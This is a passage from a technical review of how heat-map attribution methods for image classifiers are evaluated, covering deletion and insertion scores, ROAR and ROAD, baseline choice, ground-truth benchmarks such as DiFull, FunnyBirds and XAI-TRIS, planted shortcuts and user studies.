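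A map's sharpness accounts for some of this. When Novello and colleagues gave their HSIC method a finer grid, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They prefer deletion because it starts from the original photograph and gets most of its information from images close to that photograph.

Papers also use the same names for different calculations. The deletion formula in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. As the paper notes, its two scores then contain the same information if they use the same replacement, which is not true of the scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed.

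### Lost evidence or a strange image?

Because of missingness bias, the basic test cannot tell whether the output fell because evidence disappeared or because the image became strange.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new copies trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still carried most of the information about the class, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

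Hooker and colleagues also built a case with a known answer, in which only 4 of 16 input values carried information. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless values first. In the ordinary removal test, accuracy fell quickly as these values were removed, so the ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

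Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies the same remedy to heat maps. It makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better map should cause a larger drop in the new network's accuracy. They trained five networks for each combination and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

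On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation all did worse than the random ranking and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and its averaged maps for the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than single maps from the same methods.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in the next, SmoothGrad gives it 0, but both variants give it 9. They therefore highlight pixels with a strong effect even if the direction of that effect varies. Squaring a single map brought only a small gain, and Hooker and colleagues leave the rest of the improvement unexplained.

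ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a CNN diagnoses chest X-rays from a marker in the corner of the image, and a heat map correctly highlights the marker. A network retrained without markers can learn to use the lungs instead, so its accuracy may barely fall, and ROAR will give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. They recommend looking for a sudden drop as more pixels are removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the images lose when the highlighted pixels are removed, which can differ from the information the original network used.

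### ROAD: hiding the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another fault in ROAR in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. When a flat colour replaces the highlighted pixels, a retrained network can detect where they were, and their shape may reveal the class. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the position of the flat patch still shows which side it was on. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR rates the map as poor.

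To measure this leak, they trained a small CNN to classify CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with some masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may partly explain ROAR's most surprising result, that a map can do worse than random. A mask that traces the object contains a lot of information about the class, and a random mask contains none, so a map can score worse because it follows the object.

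Their remedy is to fill the gaps with values that blend in. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

value = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

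A reliable test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. Across eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients and guided back-propagation, the new filling made the results much more consistent:

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Blended filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
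| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The values are rank correlations, so 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Since retraining made little difference with the blended filling, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

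The new filling also changed the ranking. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came last of four variants with a flat colour but first with the blended filling, ahead of the squared and variance versions that had done so well in ROAR. Pixels in the middle of a large removed area get their colour from far away, so ROAD also leaves a blurred impression of the surroundings.

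With a correlation of about 0.6, the two removal orders still disagree substantially. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can identify irrelevant pixels well without ranking the important ones equally well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

### Rankings that change with the replacement value

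Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how far the choice of replacement for deleted pixels affects which method scores best. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and many kinds of replacement. These included added noise, single values such as black or the average colour, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, and it was equally unstable on a vision transformer.

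The same thing happens in a linear model, where strangeness cannot be the cause. Let the score be b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Replacing pixel i with 0 lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so removing pixels in decreasing order of wᵢxᵢ gives the best deletion score. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a black reference, occlusion and RISE all produce this order.

If the test adds random noise ξ to a pixel instead of blacking it out, the average change in the score is wᵢ times the average of ξ, which doesn't depend on the pixel's own value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both give wᵢ in a linear model, are then optimal.

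Their proof needs a correction. They draw the noise from between 0 and 1, so it brightens every pixel and raises the score wherever the weight is positive. Deleting pixels in the reverse of the gradient's order therefore gives the lowest deletion score. The order they state is correct for noise that darkens pixels. In both cases, the best ranking still depends on the replacement. For example, suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.5, and pixel B has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.9, so the score is 3.3 if b is 0.

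| Replacement | Deletion score, A first | Deletion score, B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 0.75 | B first, as in gradient × input |
| Darkened by 0.4 | 1.70 | 1.90 | A first, as in the plain gradient |

Neither map is wrong. The test rewards whichever map answers the question that its replacement poses.

This undermines any general claim, based on a single replacement, that hiding regions beats gradients or the reverse. When the replacement is black, two gradient methods and two region-hiding methods tie for first place in the linear model. Unlike the lower-scoring methods, all four take the pixel's value into account. A deletion score supports a narrower statement, such as "this map is best at finding pixels whose replacement by black lowers the score". Repeating the test with several replacements would show whether the result holds more widely.

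### The steadier insertion score

Insertion rankings on ResNet-50, which Picard and colleagues computed with 11 replacements on 14,000 explanations, changed much less. At first sight, this makes insertion look like the more reliable score.

They found a less reassuring reason for its stability. At each step of both tests, they used the network's internal representation to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training set (out-of-distribution), while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

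Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours any map that takes only a few steps to restore an image like those the network was trained on. Much the same map may do this whatever the replacement, so the rankings could agree across replacements and still be wrong. On the vision transformer, insertion was slightly unstable too.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference as a steadier measure, and the Ra-NEM paper also uses it. Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacements and 12 methods and found that its rankings still depended on the replacement. They suspect that the earlier study by Blücher and colleagues found more stability because its replacements removed little information.

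They argue that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to what the network was trained on, and none of the usual replacements did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the entire image. They also reject image generators, because these can restore the hidden evidence.

Picard and colleagues generate one replacement image per network by adjusting its pixels until the values entering the network's final layer are close to zero. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training images. But pasting patches of it into a photograph still produces an unnatural image, and a better trade-off between these two measures doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct.

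### Judging region removal by removing regions

RISE, which comes from the same paper as the two scores, rates pixels by how high the output is when they are visible, which is close to what insertion measures. Greedy searches choose regions using nearly the same quantities, and Ra-NEM trains on the scores directly. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) uses the scores to train the classifier itself, so a better score can come from a changed network as well as from a better map.

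There is a good defence against the obvious objection that these methods win because the test repeats what they have just done. Whether a region is necessary or sufficient depends on what happens when it is removed or shown alone, and the way to find out is to try it. If this is what faithfulness means, a method that measures it directly should win. Petsiuk and colleagues add that human judgement of a map can't establish whether it shows the true cause of a decision. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* acknowledges its assumption in its title and argues that, if faithfulness as the curves define it is desirable, optimising the curves is a principled way to get it.

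The defence works for claims about removing regions with the replacement that the test uses. It doesn't show that a gradient map is wrong about small changes, because the test never makes them. A method that optimises the score can also improve it by exploiting weaknesses in the network, as Fong and Vedaldi's early masks did with their swirls. A useful precaution is to score a map with a different replacement from the one used to produce it, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their simplified masks.

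Gradient methods can benefit from a similar overlap. Integrated gradients with a black reference and a deletion test with black pixels both use black to represent an absent pixel.

### Maps that fool the score

A map that contains no information should at least get a poor score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested several scores on three trivial maps, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One map was random noise, one was 1 at every pixel except one, and one, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except for a single 0 and a single 1.

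Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM used Average Drop to show their advantage over Grad-CAM. This measure is how far the network's confidence falls when the photograph is multiplied by the map. A map of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged and so gets a perfect score. HalfCAM darkens the photograph by half, which lowers many networks' confidence only slightly.

ADCC is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures, complexity and coherency. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is high for maps that highlight everything. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked photograph. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop, so it is low if any of the three is low.

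HalfCAM avoids a low value on all of them. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the new map is the same as the old one. If the darkened photograph costs the network 10% of its confidence, ADCC is

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.73

In the experiments, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods, but all three trivial maps scored low on ROAD. The ROAD score is the network's confidence after the bottom-ranked pixels are removed minus its confidence after the top-ranked ones are removed, and these differ little when a map has almost no ranking.

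ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. A map with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same score as one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, although a viewer would read them very differently. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula. They use the resulting composite score, ARCC, to compare refined maps. If HalfCAM's ROAD score is 0.02, its ARCC is about 0.06.

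ARCC also rejected the trivial maps, but two of its three parts measure compactness and stability. If a network uses most of a photograph, a faithful map of its decision must be broad, and ARCC will penalise it. Rejecting trivial maps is also a weak test, because an edge detector can produce a detailed ranking of pixels without using the network at all.

### Comparisons from 2026

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, compared gradients with region removal on networks that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. The output to explain was the average probability of the correct class inside one object. They tested two gradient methods and one occlusion method:

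- Pooled gradients, a version of Grad-CAM for this task.
- Cell-by-cell gradients, as in HiResCAM.
- Region intervention, which hides each cell of a 14 by 14 grid in turn and records the drop.

The deletion test replaced the highest-ranked fifth of the object's pixels with the average colour. On SBD, a collection of outlined objects, the probability fell by about 45% when region intervention ranked the pixels and 22% when cell-by-cell gradients did. On Pascal VOC, the figures were about 52% and 29%. Cell-by-cell gradients were the fastest and most stable. When the photograph changed slightly, their maps had a correlation of 0.98 with the original maps on both collections, compared with about 0.82 for region intervention.

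The insertion test reversed the result. On SBD, pooled gradients scored 0.281, cell-by-cell gradients 0.226 and region intervention only 0.097, and the order was the same on Pascal VOC. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to broad maps scoring better on insertion, and they treat deletion as the main measure, a choice that determines which method ranks first. Region intervention also has an advantage on the deletion test because it measures almost exactly the same thing, one cell at a time.

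The study proposes combining cell-by-cell gradients with region intervention, giving extra weight to pixels that both methods highlight. The combination beat cell-by-cell gradients on deletion in all 17 runs but did not match region intervention alone. It also takes far longer than gradients because it has to hide every cell. The study reports variation between runs but no significance tests.

*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 methods on 24 measures, 10 of them for faithfulness. It used a three-dimensional CNN that predicts from scans how soon a patient's cancer will return. The table gives the average rank of nine of the methods, where lower is better. Robustness is stability under small changes, and plausibility is agreement with the tumour's outline.

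| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| Guided back-propagation | 5.0 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Occlusion | 6.1 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Ma and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which did well on both faithfulness and plausibility. But the faithfulness ranks hardly separate most of the methods. Each method's rank varied across measures with a standard deviation of around 4, so an average over 10 measures is uncertain by more than one place. Score-CAM and occlusion, for example, are only 1.6 places apart. The plain gradient's poor result is clearer, and again shows that a plausible-looking map can score poorly on faithfulness.

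The way the study prepared its images may also have affected the plausibility ranks. The network's input was the average of two scans and the tumour's outline, so the tumour was already marked. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input, the three methods that agreed best with the outline, all multiply by the input's values or by their difference from a reference, which would make a marked area stand out. Guided back-propagation's respectable faithfulness rank also needs careful interpretation, because this network produces a single risk score and so cannot be used to test whether the method's maps distinguish between classes.

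## Tests where the decisive region is known in advance

Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Researchers can also test a heat map on images where they already know which region it should highlight. Most of these tests rely on boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. In stricter tests, researchers build the network or the dataset so that only certain pixels can affect the output.

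### Pointing at the object

Jianming Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in 2016, together with excitation back-propagation. It checks only the brightest pixel of each map. The method being tested produces a map for every class present in a photograph, and a map counts as a hit if its brightest pixel lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the average of the hit rates for each class.

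On PASCAL VOC photographs, the plain gradient of VGG-16 hit the object about 76% of the time, compared with 87.3% for RISE. On ResNet-50, CAM slightly outperformed RISE.

Guessing the centre of every photograph scores about 70% without using the network, because people usually put their subject in the middle. The plain gradient beats this by only about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on a harder set of photographs, in which the object is small and another class is present. On these, the centre guess drops to about 43% and the gradient to about 57%.

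The more basic problem is that a bounding box marks where the object is, while the network may rely on something else. If a CNN recognises balloons by the sky, a faithful map highlights the sky and is scored as a miss. A hit is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a guided back-propagation map that barely depends on the class can still hit the only large object in the image.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

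Overlap tests use more of the map, comparing all the pixels above a threshold with the region inside the object's outline. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how much the threshold matters, using 500 images of skin lesions with known outlines and a ResNet-18 that separates melanoma from other lesions. The table covers five of the study's seven methods. The last column is the area under the curve of overlap against threshold, for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

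| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score is the same at all three. The constant score suggests that its map had only two values, with each superpixel either included or excluded. The other maps lose pixels as the threshold rises.

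Aksoy recommends the area because it avoids choosing a single threshold. But two maps that rank the pixels identically can still get different areas, because the area depends on how a method spreads out its values. For example, squaring every value keeps the pixels in the same order, but a pixel at 0.6 drops to 0.36 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.5. Comparing the top 10% of pixels in every map would avoid this problem.

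The study also gives little reason to think the outlines mark what the network used. The network was right on 91.75% of the test images, but always answering "not melanoma" would have been right on 89%. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage, because Aksoy applied it one stage earlier than usual, to layers that had not been retrained on skin images.

### Grids with cells that cannot matter

In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, replaced object outlines with grids of photographs. They took photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and joined four of them, from different classes, into a 2 by 2 grid. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive importance that falls in the right cell:

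L = (positive importance in the cell) / (positive importance in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads its importance evenly scores 0.25.

In this version, the network can still use the other cells. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one cell may raise the score of the breed in the other, and a faithful map should then highlight both. Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classifier. The class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three cells, so any importance a map assigns to them is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

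They made 2,000 maps per method for VGG11 and ResNet18. At the layers where people normally use each method, the results were as follows:

| Method | Importance on cells that cannot affect the score |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided back-propagation | Almost none |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | On the second photograph of the same class |
| LayerCAM | Not on the second photograph |
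| Occlusion | Almost none |
| RISE | Scattered over other cells in about half of the images |

Grad-CAM fails because it uses one weight for each feature map. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs' ears, with an activation of 2 in both dog cells and 0 in the others. Only the top-left cell can affect the score, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get a weight of 0.25, so it gives both dogs 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient, so it gives the top-left dog 2 and the other dog 0.

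This failure matters less for ordinary networks that end in global average pooling, where averaging the gradient doesn't cause this problem. DiFull creates the uneven gradients by giving each photograph a separate classifier. Rao and colleagues describe this as a constructed setting that typical networks don't have, but a version that cuts fewer connections gave similar results.

RISE's result follows partly from its formula. Suppose the output is 1 when the top-left photograph is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the masks hide each photograph half the time. RISE gives each cell the average output over the masks that show it, which is 1 for the top-left cell and 0.5 for each of the others. The top-left cell then gets 1/2.5, or 40%, of the importance, however many masks RISE uses. Subtracting the average output from every value would raise this to 100%. Rao and colleagues also used only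 1,000 masks, which adds noise, while the original RISE experiments used at least 4,000.

Gradient methods and occlusion pass almost automatically, because a cell with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero and covering it doesn't change the output. A map of random noise confined to the right cell would also get a perfect score, since the test can't evaluate a map within that cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. DiFull can therefore expose a faulty method, but passing it is weak evidence that a map marks the decisive pixels.

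### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the end of the network, while most gradient maps explain all of it. Rao and colleagues removed this difference by applying every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

In the simple grid test, the gradient methods did badly at the input, where they placed positive importance outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input found the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Occlusion also improved at later layers, and Grad-CAM did badly at early ones. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage in localisation therefore comes from the layer it is applied to rather than from how it uses gradients.

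Blurring the input-level maps had a similar effect. The grid score counts only positive values, so neighbouring pixels with values of 5 and −4 contribute 5. Blurring spreads their sum of 1 over the area, so noise outside the right cell can cancel out. On VGG11, integrated gradients with a very wide blur (257 pixels, on a grid 448 pixels across) scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

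On ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the values between layers and so mixes up the signs of contributions. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping gradient × input on that network as well. A blur this wide leaves enough detail to identify the right quarter of an image, but not to show which part of the dog mattered.

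### Birds made of removable parts

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, allows tests at the level of object parts. A program draws cartoon birds from a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings, each in several variants, and the combination determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. The true importance of a part is how much the network's output falls when the program redraws the scene without that part.

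This design avoids two problems with hiding regions in photographs. Removing a beak reveals the background behind it, so the test doesn't need a grey patch or an inpainter. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is within the training distribution.

But this definition of importance is equivalent to covering one region at a time with a perfect replacement, so it also misses repeated evidence. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the class, both have a true importance of 0, and a method that sensibly gives each half the credit would score lower.

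In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) turned the dataset's birds into white silhouettes on black. This left 47 classes, because some had differed only in colour. They compared six methods on a ResNet-50 with three measures. Similarity is the overlap between the map and the true importance values, where 1 is perfect. Detection measures how well the map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. Divergence measures how far the map's distribution of importance is from the true one, so lower is better.

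| Method | Similarity | Detection | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last on similarity and first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high detection score to its superpixels, which easily separate a white bird from a black background. The algorithm that makes this separation does not use the network. LIME still failed to give individual parts the right importance.

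The similarity scores hardly separate the methods, because for most methods the standard deviation across images was about 0.4, several times the gap between the best and worst methods. The settings also handicapped some region-hiding methods. RISE used 600 masks that each showed only about a tenth of the image, and Kernel SHAP tested just 25 combinations of superpixels. This comparison therefore doesn't establish which approach is better, but none of the six methods came close to the true values.

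### Pixels that help without carrying information

Some pixels affect a network's output although they reveal nothing about the class. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, explain them with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that determines the class and d is unrelated noise. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient has the same magnitude for both inputs and they appear equally important, even though x₂ contains only noise.

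XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2024, recreates this situation in images. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest version, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In a harder version, both blocks appear in every image. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker. Another version moves and rotates the blocks at random. The noise is either independent at every pixel or smoothed so that nearby pixels resemble each other. When the noise is smoothed, a network can use the pixels around a block to estimate the noise on the block and subtract it.

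Gjølbye and colleagues count importance on such pixels as a false positive. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient all produce these false positives, so the problem affects both approaches. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear explanation such as LIME's and replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the linear model's output, measured over similar training images. In the two-input example, x₂ has no covariance with s, so its importance falls to 0.

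Whether this is a correction depends on what the map is meant to show. If s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the model's output is 1. Replacing x₂ with 0 raises the output to 4, so a map that highlights x₂ is faithful to the model. PatternLocal instead shows which inputs are statistically related to the class, which may be what a doctor looking for signs of disease wants. A poor XAI-TRIS score therefore does not prove that a method misidentifies what the network used.

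The main XAI-TRIS results come from a network without convolutional layers, but the team also tested a CNN on brain scans with artificial lesions. Each scan contains three to five lesions, and the CNN has to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the share of a map's importance that falls outside the lesions, first for the whole map and then only for values above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

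| Method | Whole map | Values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 54% |
| DeepLIFT | 90% | 57% |
| Plain gradient | 93% | 80% |
| Edge detector (Sobel) | 95% | 100% |
| PatternLocal with superpixels | 97% | 83% |
| LIME with superpixels | 97% | 98% |

The gradient methods did better than LIME on this measure in both columns, but even at their best, most of the importance they assigned was in the wrong place. The 54% for integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 43 points, so the brightest pixels were in the right place on some scans and almost entirely in the wrong place on others. The threshold again changed the ranking on a second measure, the distance that importance would have to move to reach the lesions. PatternLocal was worse than integrated gradients on the whole map (0.166 against 0.101, where lower is better) but better above the 0.9 threshold (0.102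 against 0.166).

These conditions favour LIME and PatternLocal, because the team tuned both methods' settings on images whose decisive regions were known, which is impossible with ordinary photographs.

### Does the network have to use the intended region?

A dataset with known evidence tests a heat map only if the network uses that evidence. The dataset that Domeniconi and colleagues published in May 2026 alongside RefineCAM, their method for combining maps from several layers, is a good test case. Its six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and they lie on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes use the same mix of backgrounds, and the scenes in the test images don't appear in the training images.

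The networks reached about 99% accuracy, and since the background can't reveal the class, they must be using the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues also assume that the correct map covers the whole shape and nothing else, but it might cover only part of the shape or include pixels outside it.

A network may need only part of the shape. One corner may be enough to tell a square from a circle, and a faithful map would then highlight only the corner. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of values in the map with the pattern in the correct answer. Suppose a shape covers 100 pixels. A map that highlights only the 25 pixels the network used scores

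25 / (√25 × √100) = 0.5

A map that highlights the whole shape and 100 pixels of irrelevant background scores

100 / (√200 × √100) ≈ 0.71

The less accurate map scores better. The XAI-TRIS tests reduce this problem by counting only importance outside the intended region, which would give the first map an error of 0% and the second 50%.

The background may also affect the output without revealing the class, as suppressor variables do. Such variables are a counterexample to the claim by Domeniconi and colleagues that any importance on the background is "definitely an error". To find the outline of an empty triangle in a crowd, a network has to compare the line with the pixels beside it, and changing those pixels may change the label.

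So far, researchers have mainly used the dataset to test the scores that papers use when the decisive region is unknown. Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten methods and checked which scores agreed best with the known shapes. Their own composite score, ARCC, agreed best, and Average Drop agreed least. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. These results depend on the same assumption about the correct map, so they may favour scores that reward maps covering the whole object. They also don't show how the CAM methods would perform in normal use, because the team again applied them to an early layer.

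In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue that known answers are trustworthy only for networks whose weights someone has set by hand, because many networks can fit the same data equally well while using it differently. They provide such networks for tabular data. But for their images of geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, they too expect a well-trained network to rely on the foreground.

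Even for a handcrafted network, the correct map depends on which output is being explained. In one benchmark test, certain inputs add the same amount to every class score, so softmax cancels their effect. The benchmark treats these inputs as irrelevant, which is right for the probability but wrong for the class score.

FunnyBirds and DiFull handle the problem better because neither has to assume what the network learned. FunnyBirds measures how the trained network's output changes when a part is removed, and DiFull cuts the connections between some image regions and the output.

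### Planted shortcuts

Heat maps are often expected to reveal when a network has learned the wrong thing. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in the training images, confirming that the network relies on it, and checking whether the maps highlight it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) gave photographs random new labels, then altered each one according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that labels new images accurately must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the image predicts the label. They tested both gradient-based and sensitivity-based methods, including the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The methods didn't reliably assign importance to the altered area.

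The researchers in that test knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They tested heat maps from four gradient back-propagation methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation. The maps were ineffective at revealing unknown shortcuts, especially ones with no visible outline, such as a blurred background. They also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not.

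Blur is difficult for any heat map to reveal because it changes the whole background instead of adding an object. A map can highlight the background but can't show that its sharpness matters. The snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf photographs was much easier to notice, which probably helped LIME's explanations reveal it.

False alarms are a separate problem, because a highlighted hospital marker may be a shortcut the network uses or just a high-contrast object that the method tends to highlight. Swapping the marker and running the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did, can distinguish the two.

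### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with outlines that radiologists drew around signs of disease. They tested seven methods, including occlusion, most of which use gradients or feature maps. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best. The team also measured how well other radiologists' markings of the same images matched the outlines, and all seven methods did significantly worse than these radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

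Lesion size had a similar effect in Aksoy's results on skin images. Grad-CAM's area score rose from 0.046 for small lesions to 0.171 for large ones, and XRAI's rose from 0.106 to 0.254. Aksoy also cites a 2024 mammogram study in which the best method was only 41% accurate at highlighting the areas relevant to the diagnosis.

If a map poorly matches a radiologist's outline, either the map may misrepresent the network or the network may be using something other than the disease. Both are reasons for a hospital not to use the map to locate disease, but only the first is a fault in the mapping method.

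### Whether maps help people

If a map shows what drives a network's output, people who study several maps should get better at predicting that output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 online participants, who saw images with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for new images. A control group saw no useful explanation.

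Five of the study's six methods used gradients (the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM), and the sixth, occlusion, was sensitivity-based. Maps helped people detect a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, and also helped with a task in which the network told similar leaves apart by features that most people didn't know. None of the methods helped on ImageNet photographs that the network often misclassified.

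One likely reason is that the location of the evidence is informative only when it is surprising. People change their expectations of the network when they learn that it uses the snow, but learning that it uses the dog does not explain why it chose the wrong breed. The study also found that faithfulness scores poorly predicted how useful a method was to people.

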